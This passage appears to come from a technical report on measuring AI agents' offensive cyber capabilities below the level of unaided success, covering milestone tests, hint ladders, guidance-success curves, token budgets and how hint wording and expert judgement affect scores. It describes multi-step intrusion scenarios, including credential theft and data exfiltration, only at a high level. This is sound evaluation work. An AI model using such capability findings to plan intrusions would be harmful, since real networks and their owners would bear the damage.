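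Prepared states can make an estimate too low or too high. On the agent script task, only 7 of 100 runs passed the first milestone, and those seven solutions were poor. Starting the second stage from them gave the estimate of 0.1%, while starting it from a human-written solution gave 4.3%. The real rate was 1%. A clean human solution can spare the agent the consequences of its earlier mistakes, but it can also leave the agent with files and methods that it would not have chosen.

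### When every run fails at every stage

A milestone test can also end without any successes, a record that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call a clean sheet. Their limits of 169 and 10 stage attempts keep the risk of completion at or below 1% and come from a record of four stages with ten failures at each.

The evaluator first rules out, at 97.5% confidence, any set of success rates that would make the record of 40 straight failures less likely than 1 in 40. If all four stages have the same success rate p, the highest rate that remains is 8.8%, the solution to (1 − p)^40 = 1/40. Equal rates make the chance of four successes in a row as large as possible, so that chance is at most p^4, or about 1 in 16,600.

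If every failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. Such a run can begin at B − 3 of the B attempts, so the risk is at most (B − 3) × p^4, which stays below 1% up to B = 169. A more exact computer calculation raises the limit to 185, because a new run can begin only after a failure.

If the agent keeps its progress, the four successes can come at any point. At p = 8.8%, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in 10 attempts and 1.2% in 11, so the certificate covers at most 10 attempts.

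The difference is much larger for longer campaigns. To show at the same confidence that a four-stage task has at most a 1 in 10,000 risk over a million attempts, an evaluator needs about 1,200 failures if the agent always starts again, and about 16 million if it never loses progress. Real intrusions usually fall between these cases. An attacker keeps a stolen password when the next exploit fails, but may have to start again if defenders find the compromised machine and disconnect it.

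The certificate also depends on an unchecked assumption that no stage is easier in real use than from its prepared state. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the transport assumption. It fails if the agent learns from earlier attempts, or if the prepared states are harder to continue from than the ones the agent would reach itself. The certificate also assumes that the agent cannot skip a stage or use another route.

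Multiplying the success rates of separate stages can underestimate an agent's chance of completing them all when the same hidden cause affects every stage. Suppose a task has two stages, and one network in ten has a weakness that makes both easy, while no attack works on the others. If the evaluator tests each stage on a new random network, the agent passes each one 10% of the time, and multiplying the two rates gives 1%. In a real campaign the agent attacks one network throughout, so it has a 10% chance of passing both stages.

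If Agent B failed every run at the two hard steps, that would prove very little. If the evaluator decides beforehand to test only steps 2 and 4 and to treat the other three as certain successes, B fails all ten runs at both steps in about two thirds of evaluations. By the same reasoning, that result would be consistent with success rates of up to 17% at each step, or 2.8% for a complete run without any failures. This limit is about 130 times B's true success rate and is even higher than A's.

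### Weighting steps by difficulty

An evaluator who counts completed steps can give harder ones more weight. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes an early version of a scoring system for the difficulty of multi-step cyber operations. SOLVE+ is designed to rate test scenarios, but an evaluator could adapt it to weight the steps supplied to an agent.

The designers of a test first split the scenario into steps. For each step, they score five capabilities: finding vulnerabilities, developing exploits, reconnaissance, deceiving people, and operational security, which means avoiding detection. The scores usually run from 0 to 10 and represent difficulty for humans. A total below 4 is within reach of a newcomer, and a total of 9 or more usually requires top security skills. The capability scores, c1 to c5, combine into one score for the step:

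step score = ln(e^c1 + e^c2 + e^c3 + e^c4 + e^c5 − 4)

Each extra point multiplies a capability's contribution by about 2.7, so the hardest part of a step dominates its score. Two capabilities that each score 3.0 give a combined 3.7, not 6. Subtracting 4 makes a step score zero when all five of its capabilities score zero. The n step scores combine in the same way, with n − 1 in place of 4. The designers also add one fifth of a separate score for planning the whole operation.

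Irregular applied the system to a ten-step exercise based on the methods of APT29, a hacking group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The whole scenario had a difficulty score of 5.4, which is within reach of an experienced security researcher. Step 8, in which the attacker uses stolen credentials to reach a second machine, was the hardest step, at 3.4. Step 7, collecting and exfiltrating data from the first machine, scored 3.0, and step 9, collecting data on the second, scored 0.8.

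Each of these steps is a tenth of the task in a plain count. In the formula, step 8 contributes about 30% of the total before the logarithm is taken, step 7 about 20% and step 9 about 1%. If an evaluator completed steps 7 and 8 for the agent, the score for the remaining work would fall from 5.4 to about 4.7, assuming planning stayed equally hard. If the evaluator completed only step 9, the score would still round to 5.4.

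An evaluator could apply the same approach to hints by scoring a task with and without a hint and using the difference as the amount of help. In the scoring guide for how widely an attacker must search, a task scores 0 if it provides the exact address and service to attack, and 3 if the attacker must combine a few related sources to identify them. Unlike a token count, the difference in scores would be the same whether the hint states a fact in six tokens or sixty.

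The weights still depend on judgement. Irregular acknowledges that the scale is subjective and tries to limit disagreement with written scoring guides and peer review. It describes the one-fifth weight for planning as a current best estimate.

A larger problem is that the scores describe difficulty for people. An agent may remember the solution to a step that would take an expert days, and fail at one that a newcomer finds easy. Completing the expert-level step for that agent would count as a lot of help but make little difference. The weights would also be the same for Agents A and B, although step 2 is ten times as hard for B. Weights based on each agent's own success rates would avoid this, but the evaluator would have to measure those rates first, and the weights would again be the bits of a success ratio.

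## Whether help measures give a continuous signal below unaided success

Evaluators can measure help in hints, bits, tokens or steps. Whether these measures can rank agents that fail alone depends on how the agents' success rates change as help increases. If an agent's success rate rises gradually, the amount of help it needs to reach a given rate indicates its ability. If success jumps from 0% to 100% at one hint, agents of quite different ability may all jump at the same hint, and the evaluator still cannot tell them apart. In either case, the result describes what an agent can do now and does not predict when a later model will succeed alone.

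### The guidance–success curve

A guidance–success curve plots an agent's success rate against the amount of help it received. The simplest formula for such a curve is logistic:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d + v)))

Here, a is the agent's ability, d is the task's difficulty and v is the value of the help, all on the same scale. The sum a − d + v is the agent's log-odds of success, the natural logarithm of the ratio of its chance of success to its chance of failure. A sum of 0 gives a success rate of 50%, 1 gives 73%, and −4 gives 1.8%. Li and colleagues fitted a version of this curve, with an extra term for guessing, to maths problems with part of the solution revealed.

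Adding v to a implies that enough help can make up for any lack of ability. In *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023) call such quantities compensatory and add them. When a task needs all of several abilities, they multiply the abilities instead. In their test, agents had to find a reward in a simulated arena, and good navigation was useless to an agent that could not see the reward.

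Help measurements yield a single scale for ranking agents only under these conditions:

1. An agent's success rate rises with help, or at least does not fall.
2. The curves of different agents do not cross. Otherwise the agent that needs less help to reach 20% may need more to reach 50%.
3. The smallest available hint does not take an agent from near 0% to near 100%.

The logistic formula also requires parallel curves, because the same hint adds the same v to every agent's log-odds. The log-odds of agents A and B from the five-step exercise don't meet this requirement.

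| Hints given | Agent A | Agent B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.8 | −8.4 | 4.6 |
| Step 2 | −1.3 | −3.8 | 2.5 |
| Steps 2 and 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The step 2 hint adds 2.5 to A's log-odds and 4.6 to B's, so the hint has no single value. The probabilities of success at each step multiply, so help with step 2 cannot make up for weakness at step 4. The curves never cross, so the agents rank in the same order wherever the evaluator measures them, but the distance between them varies. B's rise from 2% to 73% on the second hint also nearly violates the third condition.

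### Choosing the next hint level

A run is most informative when the success rate is 50%, because its outcome is then hardest to predict. Under the logistic formula, the information from one run is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. One run at 50% gives about as much information as 12 runs at A's unaided rate of 2.2%, or about 1,100 runs at B's 0.022%.

Adaptive tests use this fact to reduce the number of runs. The evaluator starts at a middle hint level, estimates the agent's ability from the result, and chooses the level at which the formula predicts about 50% success. The evaluator repeats this after each run until new runs barely change the estimate.

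This rule would fail in the five-step exercise. With both hints, each agent succeeds 73% of the time, which is closer to 50% than either agent's rate with the step 2 hint alone, so the rule would have both agents tested at the one level where their success rates are identical. The rule works only if the agents' curves are roughly parallel. An evaluator should first try the ladder on agents whose difference is already known, and then use only the levels that preserve that difference.

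If an agent never succeeds, an ordinary fit of the curve pushes its estimated ability towards minus infinity, because a lower ability always fits an unbroken record of failures better. A common remedy is to penalise extreme values. AISI's *More compute, more capability* uses a penalised logistic fit for a related purpose, estimating how long a cyber task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%.

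A penalty gives a finite answer, but for an agent with no successes that answer comes largely from the penalty. One standard penalty is equivalent to adding half a success and half a failure to the record. Ten failures then give a success rate of 4.5% (0.5/11), and twenty give 2.4% (0.5/21). An agent tested twenty times would look about half as able as one tested ten times, although neither succeeded. It is more honest to report an upper limit on the success rate at the highest hint level, then add stronger hints, up to the complete reference solution if necessary. An agent that fails even with the solution in its prompt probably has a problem with its tools or with following instructions.

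### Six systems at three hint levels

The full results of *AgentCyberRange* allow a direct test of the conditions, because six systems attempted the same tasks at all three information levels. The table gives each system's average success rate (%) over three attempts.

| System | Web, Level 0 | Web, Level 1 | Web, Level 2 | Post-exploitation, Level 0 | Post-exploitation, Level 1 | Post-exploitation, Level 2 |
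|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1 | 32.1 | 33.0 | 31.7 | 32.5 | 46.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5 | 20.6 | 23.9 | 15.0 | 10.6 | 30.1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.4 | 21.5 | 20.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 17.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.2 | 14.5 | 20.6 | 12.2 | 10.6 | 16.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2 | 14.8 | 14.8 | 11.4 | 10.6 | 14.7 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 3.0 | 12.1 | 10.0 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 13.0 |
| Average | 10.4 | 19.3 | 20.4 | 14.8 | 13.9 | 23.0 |

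No system scored zero overall, so this is milder than a true floor effect. The closest case is the tie between DeepSeek and GLM, which each found 8.2% of the web flaws without hints. They were still tied when given a list of vulnerable pages. When the hints also named the type of each flaw, DeepSeek rose to 20.6% and GLM did not improve further. The resulting gap of 5.8 points is about two standard errors if every attempt at every flaw counts as independent. It is probably fewer than that, because a single run covers all the flaws in an application. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one pair picked out of many.

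On the post-exploitation track, hints widened Claude Opus 4.7's lead but narrowed the spread among the other systems. Opus led Qwen by 2 points without hints and by 12 at Level 2. The scores of the four systems below Opus spanned 7 points without hints and 5 at Level 2.

The systems mostly kept the same order across levels. GPT-5.5 came first and Kimi last at every level of both tracks. The rank correlation between Level 0 and Level 2 is 0.90 on web tasks and 1 on post-exploitation. Some curves cross in between. On the web track, Qwen overtook Opus at Level 1 and fell behind again at Level 2, but the differences are small enough to be chance. Because the order was so stable, scores with help added little information about how these six systems rank beyond what their unaided scores had already shown.

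Success did not always rise with help. All twelve curves end higher than they start, but of the 24 steps between neighbouring levels, six go down and one is flat. Four of the six falls occurred when the systems received a map of the network. The largest, for Opus, may have little to do with the map. Opus refused to continue in 12 trials, which the researchers excluded. It also used an average of 20 million tokens at Level 1 and about 40 million at the other two levels, if the figures are in millions of tokens, as they appear to be.

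The steps between levels are uneven for the average system, as they were for GPT-5.5, and they remain uneven when the rates are converted to log-odds. The curves are not parallel either, since the list of pages raised the log-odds by 0.4 for Opus and 1.5 for Kimi.

Nothing in the table jumps from near 0% to near 100%, but an average over many tasks can rise smoothly even if each task is all or nothing. Suppose 100 tasks each require one missing fact, and each hint level reveals the fact for ten more tasks. The average then rises ten points per level, even though each task goes straight from 0% to 100%.

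The repeated attempts give some evidence that many individual flaws have success rates between 0% and 100%, as a continuous signal requires. At Level 2, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek each found 48 of the 110 web flaws at least once in three attempts. GPT-5.5 found each of its 48 in 2.3 attempts on average, and DeepSeek found each of its 48 in 1.4. If a system either always or never found a given flaw, both averages would be 3.

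The ranking in that comparison also depends on how success is defined. At Level 2, GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek by 12 points in average success, but the two tie on the number of flaws found at least once. A guidance–success curve may therefore look quite different for an attacker who can try three times than for one who gets a single chance.

### Hints that help one agent and hinder another

A controlled experiment with a single hint poses a more serious threat to a common scale. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) built a practice network in which an agent must find a generated value, take a series of other actions, and then use the value again. In early tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 5 of 15 runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 15. Flash had never found the value in nine of its ten failures, so those failures were not the memory problem they appeared to be.

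The researchers first tried a hint that repeated the value the agent had seen earlier. This test revealed almost nothing, because both runs got far enough to receive the message in only two of five matched pairs, and in those pairs the agent succeeded with or without the hint. Flash often got stuck much earlier, trying to log in to a remote-access service when it should have been exploring the web services. They therefore wrote a new hint that identified the services, and delivered it after the agent's second command.

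They ran Flash on 92 versions of the network, once with this hint and once with a placebo, a message of the same length and layout but no useful content. Software faults spoiled five pairs of runs. In the other 87, Flash found the value 95.4% of the time with the hint and 65.5% with the placebo. Only the hinted run found it in 29 pairs, and only the placebo run did in 3, an imbalance that would occur by chance about three times in a million. Success on the whole task rose by the same amount, 29.9 points, from 64.4% to 94.3%.

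The researchers then repeated the experiment with the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, using the same networks and messages. The effect reversed, and the newer model found the value less often with the hint than with the placebo. No single v in the logistic formula can represent a hint that helps one agent and hurts another. The experiment shows that an evaluator cannot fix a hint's value on an old model and reuse it for a new one. It covers only one hint on one task, so it does not show how common such reversals are.

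Extra information can also change how an agent spends its effort. In the CyberGym study, Wang and colleagues counted a GPT-4.1 agent's failure patterns at each information level. Some became slightly more common at the higher levels. When the agent received a stack trace or a patch, it often used many steps on unproductive file searches.

Even without hints, the ranking of agents changes from task to task. AISI reports that newer models do better than their predecessors on average but worse on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. A single ability score cannot show that two agents each beat the other on some tasks. The curves are therefore more reliable when averaged over a fixed set of tasks than when measured on a single task.

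### Jumps and all-or-nothing scoring

In OpenAI's cyber-range test, all three models failed when given a rough plan and succeeded reliably when given part of the solution code. The third condition rules out this kind of jump, which may come from the agent, the spacing of the hints or the scoring.

The argument about scoring comes from a debate over whether language models acquire abilities suddenly as they get larger. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many apparent jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric. If a model must get every part of an answer right to score, steady improvement in each part can look like a sudden improvement overall. Suppose a task has five equally hard steps. When the success rate per step rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, success on the whole task rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. When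 they rescored published results with continuous metrics, most jumps became smooth curves.

A pass mark can have the same effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, describes a hidden score that rises with model size and a benchmark that records only whether the score exceeds a threshold. The recorded result jumps from 0 to 1 even though the score rises gradually. Both arguments also apply when the amount of help increases instead of model size. A series of hints may move an agent steadily closer to a working attack while the evaluator still records every attempt as a failure.

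Later studies found jumps that remained under continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) used two sets of multiple-choice questions to test versions of models saved during training. It replaced right-or-wrong marks with the probability of the correct option, and with the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the predicted probabilities. Both continuous measures improved markedly only after the model's prediction error in training fell below a certain point. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once.

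Researchers also disagree about what counts as smooth. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, considers four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Most readers would call this a jump, but it would not qualify as one under the criterion used in one of Schaeffer and colleagues' analyses.

On cyber tasks, help measures most clearly fail to give a continuous signal when success depends on one insight. Suppose an attack is easy once the agent realises that a server reuses a random number, and impossible until then. A hint to study the login code changes nothing, while a hint to check the random numbers gives the answer away. With the second hint, the agent's success rate jumps from almost 0% to almost 100%. Partial credit can't fill the gap because there is no partial progress to reward.

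Of two agents that both fail this task, one might have the idea once in 100 runs and the other once in 10,000. A hint can reveal that difference only if it makes the idea more likely without stating it. This is possible when the agent can find the idea by searching. If it is guessing among 64 possible causes, each hint that rules out half of those remaining doubles its chance of guessing correctly, so six hints raise that chance from 1.6% to 100%. If the agent lacks a necessary concept, narrowing the list does not help. An evaluator who sees success jump between two hint levels should therefore try to write a hint that falls between them. The jump in OpenAI's test may well have occurred because the hint levels were too far apart.

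All-or-nothing scoring can still be the right choice for other purposes. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that a metric also has to correspond to real mastery of the task. An attacker who has completed nine tenths of an exploit still cannot access the target. Continuous scores are useful for comparing agents that fall short of success, but they do not measure harm.

### Signals that need no help

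Even without giving any help, an evaluator may be able to distinguish between agents that fail on their own, most directly by running them many more times. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, an evaluator needs 136 runs of Agent A and about 13,700 of Agent B. On its narrower cyber tasks, AISI paid an average of about $10 per run with a limit of 50 million tokens. At that price, the runs would cost about $1,400 for A and $137,000 for B. Repeated sampling measures the unaided success rate directly and doesn't require writing hints, but for agents as weak as B it is too expensive to use on many tasks.

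The same number of tokens can also go into fewer, longer runs. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared long runs with independent attempts on four benchmarks, using Elo ratings, which come from chess. With independent attempts, ten times the budget adds exactly 400 points, or odds of ten to one, because the side with ten times as many attempts is ten times as likely to have made the best one. Single long runs gained faster than this at first. Past a certain length, which varied with the system and the task, they gained more slowly, and it became better to start a new run.

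For cyber tasks, that point may come late. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) found in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that splitting a budget over parallel attempts worked best on question-answering tasks and worst on tasks where the agent changes its environment. They did not include cyber tasks in this comparison, but an agent carrying out an intrusion clearly changes its environment.

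Giving partial credit for checkpoints is much cheaper. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on ten capture-the-flag machines. In preliminary tests, no agent obtained the final flag on any of them. The researchers used published solutions to divide each challenge into checkpoints, such as identifying a service or getting a first foothold. Over three runs per challenge, GPT-5.1 Codex Max completed an average of 35% of the checkpoints, and the weakest model, Nemotron-3 Nano, completed 5%. A single run of all ten models on all ten challenges cost about $70.

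These scores clearly separate the best and worst models, but four models scored between 20% and 22%, with overlapping ranges. The method also depends on who or what awards the credit. Human markers agreed well, with a kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The best automatic marker, which used one language model to summarise each run and another to judge it, reached a kappa of 0.72 against the human markers. When a different model wrote the summaries, kappa fell below zero whichever model did the judging.

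Checkpoint credit can also reward early progress that brings an agent no closer to the hard part of the attack. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that agents made most of their progress in the first 20 steps, much of it in reconnaissance, and then lost their way. The table shows how much this matters in the five-step exercise by giving the number of runs per agent needed before the expected difference between A and B equals two standard errors.

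| Signal | Runs per agent |
|---|---|
| Success on the whole task, unaided | about 184 |
| Average number of steps completed, unaided | about 83 |
| Success at step 2 among runs that reach it, unaided | about 55 |
| Success on the whole task with the step 2 hint | about 20 |

The hint is the most efficient signal here, partly because it works perfectly by assumption. The third row needs no hint and uses the same runs as the second, but it is more efficient because it measures only the step that holds both agents back. Shao, Fang and colleagues analyzed their checkpoints this way. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed the task in 205 of the 210 runs in which it found the value, so its main weakness was the search. An evaluator who already has checkpoint records should calculate these conditional rates before writing any hints.

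Counting steps works best on long tasks, where agents can complete very different numbers of steps. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on the 32-step range The Last Ones, which none of them finished. At 10 million tokens per run, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On a second range, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the newest models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 steps, so step counts can also cluster near the bottom of the scale.

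Progress on these ranges also rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the token budget. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps completed by up to 59%, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau. The slope of this curve can distinguish between agents that never finish, since one may still be improving at the limit while another has stalled. But a flat curve is ambiguous. In the tests McFadyen and colleagues analysed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving on the range, apparently because it could get no further, while Claude Mythos Preview levelled off because it had already completed most of the steps.

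### Why a help score needs a fixed token budget

If extra tokens can raise success as much as a hint does, a help score can't be interpreted without knowing the token budget. As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That sixfold increase is a gain of 2.6 bits, more than any hint level in *AgentCyberRange* gave any of the six systems. About 8% of AISI's tasks were first solved only between 10 and 50 million tokens. AISI also found that no model could complete the cyber range The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who set the limit at 10 million would conclude that every model needs help there.

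Many hints work partly by saving tokens. Suppose an agent needs 5 million tokens to find a vulnerable page and 2 million to exploit it. With a limit of 4 million, it always fails alone but always succeeds if a hint identifies the page. With a limit of 10 million, it succeeds either way, so the hint makes no difference to the success rate. A tight limit reduces success most on long tasks, because the tokens an agent needs grow almost in proportion to the time a skilled human would take.

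The token budget also affects comparisons between agents. In AISI's tests, newer models made better use of extra tokens, so the gap between older and newer models widened as the budget rose. One recent model could handle cyber tasks of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. Two agents that need the same hints on a small budget may therefore need different amounts of help on a large one.

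A fixed limit has to cover everything the agent receives. On a hint ladder where the agent continues after each hint, an agent on its third hint has also had more tokens than one still working alone, so the unguided runs need the same total number of tokens. Feedback on wrong answers also has to stay the same. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly on difficult academic questions. Resubmission raised success by 9 points without feedback, and by 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was correct.

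AISI recommends reporting results at several token budgets, which can also indicate what kind of help a hint gave. If a hint loses its value as the budget grows, it mainly saved the agent a search it could have done alone. If it helps just as much at 50 million tokens as at 5 million, it probably supplied something the agent could not find.

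## How far the measures depend on the wording of hints

Two evaluators who have the same token budget and intend to supply the same fact can still give an agent different amounts of help. The table lists four ways help can vary and the measures each affects most.

| What varies | Example | Measures it affects most |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, with the same content | "Look in the archive folder" or "The folder to look in is archive" | Success rate at an information level, value of a hint in bits |
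| Specificity | Pointing to the login code or naming the flaw in it | Information levels, hint counts |
| Timing and position | Before the run or after the agent's fiftieth command | Hint ladders, counts of interventions |
| The person who helps | Two experts reading the same list of proposed actions | Expert bits, Expert Completion Ratio, counts of interventions |

The milestone method uses no hints, so their wording can't affect it, but it depends on who prepares the starting states, as the agent script task showed.

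### Rewording with the same content

No published study appears to have systematically reworded hints for cyber agents. The closest is *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark that divides penetration testing into stages and scores a model's answer at each one. The researchers wrote a second version of the instructions for each stage, and two of them checked that only the wording had changed. They tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and Qwen-Max on both versions. The 24 pairs of scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by 0.032 on average, and 19 pairs differed by 0.03 or less. In the worst case, the share of a target's weaknesses that GPT-3.5-Turbo found fell from 0.41 to 0.25.

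This result is reassuring but limited. Each comparison uses one rewording, and some of the average difference must be due to chance. The test also covers only instructions for single stages, while a hint in a full run can influence every command that follows.

*Memento No More* (2025), a study of training agents to absorb hints, used Llama 3.1-70B to rephrase hints that people had written for an agent that answers questions using software tools. The agent's average success rate was 91.8% with the original hints and 91.9% with the rephrased ones. Its success rates in the six subject areas rose or fell by up to 2.3 points. However, an agent that succeeds more than 90% of the time has little room to improve. Several of the hints, such as to print the final answer before finishing, would be useful on almost any task. Under METR's test, these are general instructions and not help, so the result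 may not apply to a hint about one particular server.

Early research on prompt wording used single questions. By 2024, Sclar et al. and Mizrahi et al. had shown that language models are sensitive to how an instruction is phrased. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) cites both and adds that when an agent misreads an instruction, the error can carry over into its later actions.

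In recent results, the effect of wording ranges from almost none to a complete reversal. In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 19 reasoning problems in eight versions, including a paraphrase, a reordering of the facts and a shortened text. The most stable model, the fairly small Qwen3-30B, gave an equivalent response 79.6% of the time. Larger models were less stable, so an evaluator can't assume that wording matters less for more capable agents. *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) tested small models on four neutral wordings of each task. No model's score moved by more than 0.054 on one task, but on another task Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.913 with one wording and 0.551 with a different one.

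*Read and Ignore* (2026) found the largest changes in a language agent. It studied what small models do when a prompt leaves them free to choose. In an education scenario, a Qwen model reported that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original prompt, 0% with one rewording and 100% with another.

The difference may depend on how many reasonable actions a task allows, an explanation that *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) suggests for its own results. In a customer-service test with few valid actions, a reworded request usually leads to the same action. In open-ended research tasks, a slightly different reading can start the agent on a different search, and the error then grows. A cyber range is more like the research tasks, so the small differences in PentestEval may understate the effect of wording over a full intrusion.

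Rewording can also expose a fault outside the model. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), a second model rewrote the requests that an agent received. Some failures then occurred because the software that matched requests to steps of the task matched the new wording to the wrong step and blocked work the agent still had to do. The agent acted correctly when it received the same sentence directly. An evaluator whose scaffolding processes hints should therefore check the logs before attributing a failure to the model.

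### Specificity

A test of wording is fair only if every version contains the same facts, and small changes of meaning are easy to miss. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) used one language model to write about 2,000 rewordings of instructions for robots and screened them in two ways. Of the 118 rejected versions, a model acting as judge rejected 115, and a numerical measure of similarity rejected only 3. One rejected version changed "placing" an object to "dropping" it but still scored 0.93 for similarity, where 1 means identical. Changing "the server reuses a random number" to "the server may reuse a random number" in a cyber hint would be just as easy to overlook.

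How specific a hint is affects scores much more than how it is worded. At one stage of PentestEval, a model has to decide which weakness to attack next. Nine models averaged 0.25 with the ordinary instructions and 0.50 when they were also given the correct goal of each step, such as logging in as administrator. That gain is about eight times the average change from rewording.

*PentestEval* also tried adding an instruction to reason step by step, with no new facts about the target. The average rose only to 0.31, but the effect varied widely between models. DeepSeek-R1 gained 0.23, while Qwen-Max lost 0.07. If a hint for DeepSeek-R1 combined such an instruction with a fact, the evaluator could easily attribute the whole improvement to the fact.

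Hint counts handle specificity worst, because they count a vague hint the same as one that gives the step away. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* contrasts two hints for an algebra problem, one that suggests factoring the left-hand side and one that gives the factors. In the five-step exercise, a vague hint might double Agent A's success rate at step 2, which is worth one bit, while a hint that gives the step away is worth 3.3 bits. An evaluator who gave the first hint and an evaluator who gave the second could both report that A needed one hint.

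### Timing, position and uptake

Agents often have limited memory, so the position of a hint affects how long it remains available. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, ran four models 100 times each against the same deliberately vulnerable server. For the three cloud models, the software kept only the opening messages and the ten most recent ones, or about five exchanges. For the fourth, which ran locally, it kept everything. Erdem gave no hints, but a hint in the opening message would have remained available to all four models, while one sent halfway through would have disappeared after about five exchanges for the three cloud models.

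The form of a hint also matters. *SPROUT* (2026), which trains agents for software engineering, considered two ways of guiding an agent back onto a useful path. When the guidance came as an outside message, the agent often recited it and used it to justify later actions. *SPROUT* therefore wrote the guidance as the agent's own next turn, with brief reasoning and real commands. This second form gives the agent a completed step as well as advice, so an evaluator measuring help should not record it as an ordinary hint.

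An agent may also never receive a hint that the evaluator has made available. In *NYU CTF Bench*, Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024) examined 31 conversations in which GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 attempted a web challenge called Smug Dino. The website had a hint page that revealed the year and nature of the flaw, but only to visitors who entered correct details about the server. In 97% of the conversations, the agent never obtained the hint, although GPT-4 understood what the page was for in 76% of its conversations. GPT-4 found the flag in 47% of its conversations, nearly always without the hint.

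An evaluator who counted that page as help the agent received would have been wrong in almost every run. Comparing agents that found the hint with those that did not would also be misleading, because finding it required competent reconnaissance. The fair comparison is between runs where the page was available and runs where it was not, whether or not the agent opened it.

Delivering hints directly avoids this problem but does not guarantee that the agent will use them. The evaluator can measure uptake, the share of runs in which the agent acts on the hint within its next few commands. Suppose the step 2 hint is worded awkwardly and Agent A acts on it only half the time. Its success rate is then 12% instead of 22%, and the measured value of the hint falls from 3.3 bits to 2.5, although the hint's content is the same.

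### Disagreement between experts

Højmark and colleagues warned that expert bits depend heavily on the expert, but did not measure how much two experts differ. For example, suppose Agent A's list at step 2 has a harmless scan in second place and the decisive command in tenth. A strict expert skips the scan and picks the tenth action, which counts as 6.78 bits. A lenient expert accepts the scan as progress, for 2.58 bits, then finds the decisive command in tenth place on the next list, which adds 6.78 bits for a total of 9.36.

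The 2.58-bit difference between the experts is almost as large as the 3.2 bits that separated A and B in the guided runs they finished. If a strict expert guided B and a lenient one guided A, the two agents could look equally able.

Experts also know different attacks. *PentestEval* had five experts explore its targets independently to avoid relying on a single attack strategy, but acknowledges that they may still have missed some routes. An expert who doesn't know a route will reject the first action along it, which will raise the agent's bit total.

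The evaluator can measure disagreement between experts with little extra work by saving the lists of proposed actions and asking a second expert to judge them without seeing the first expert's picks. The evaluator has to compare the picks one list at a time, because a different pick would have led to a different next list. In the study by Al-Kaswan and colleagues, human markers agreed well about which checkpoints an agent had completed, but agreement on finished work is a poor substitute for this comparison because an expert guiding a run has to judge each action before seeing its result.

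### Telling a wording effect from chance

With the step 2 hint, Agent A's true success rate is 22%. Over ten runs, the standard error of the measured rate is √(0.22 × 0.78 / 10), or about 13 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two wordings with ten runs each is about 19 points. Even if the two wordings are equally good, their measured rates will differ by 20 points or more in about 41% of comparisons.

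The number of runs needed to detect a difference between two true success rates, p1 and p2, is approximately:

runs per wording = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The evaluator needs about 217 runs per wording to detect that the awkward wording lowers A's rate from 22% to 12%, and about 305 to detect that a better wording raises it from 22% to 32%. The second number is larger because chance variation is greater at rates closer to 50%. At AISI's average of about $10 per run on its narrower tasks, the two comparisons would cost about $4,300 and $6,100 for one agent and one task.

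Measuring uptake takes far fewer runs. If A acts on one wording 95% of the time and on the other 50%, the same formula gives about 12 runs per wording. The formula is rough for so few runs, so 20 would be safer.

Erdem recommends at least 30 runs for each model and target, and closer to 100 to detect medium-sized differences. Fewer are not enough because runs vary even when the prompt and target stay the same. Under those conditions, GPT-4o-mini followed 98 different sequences of attack phases in his 100 runs. But even 100 runs per wording would reliably detect a rise from 22% only if it reached about 40% or more.

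The order of the runs can also distort a comparison of wordings. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded at one of Erdem's attacks in 84% of its first 50 runs and 54% of its last 50, most likely because Anthropic's overloaded servers cut many runs short. An evaluator who had used one wording for the first half and another for the second would have mistaken this 30-point drop for an effect of the wording. Alternating the wordings from run to run avoids this error.

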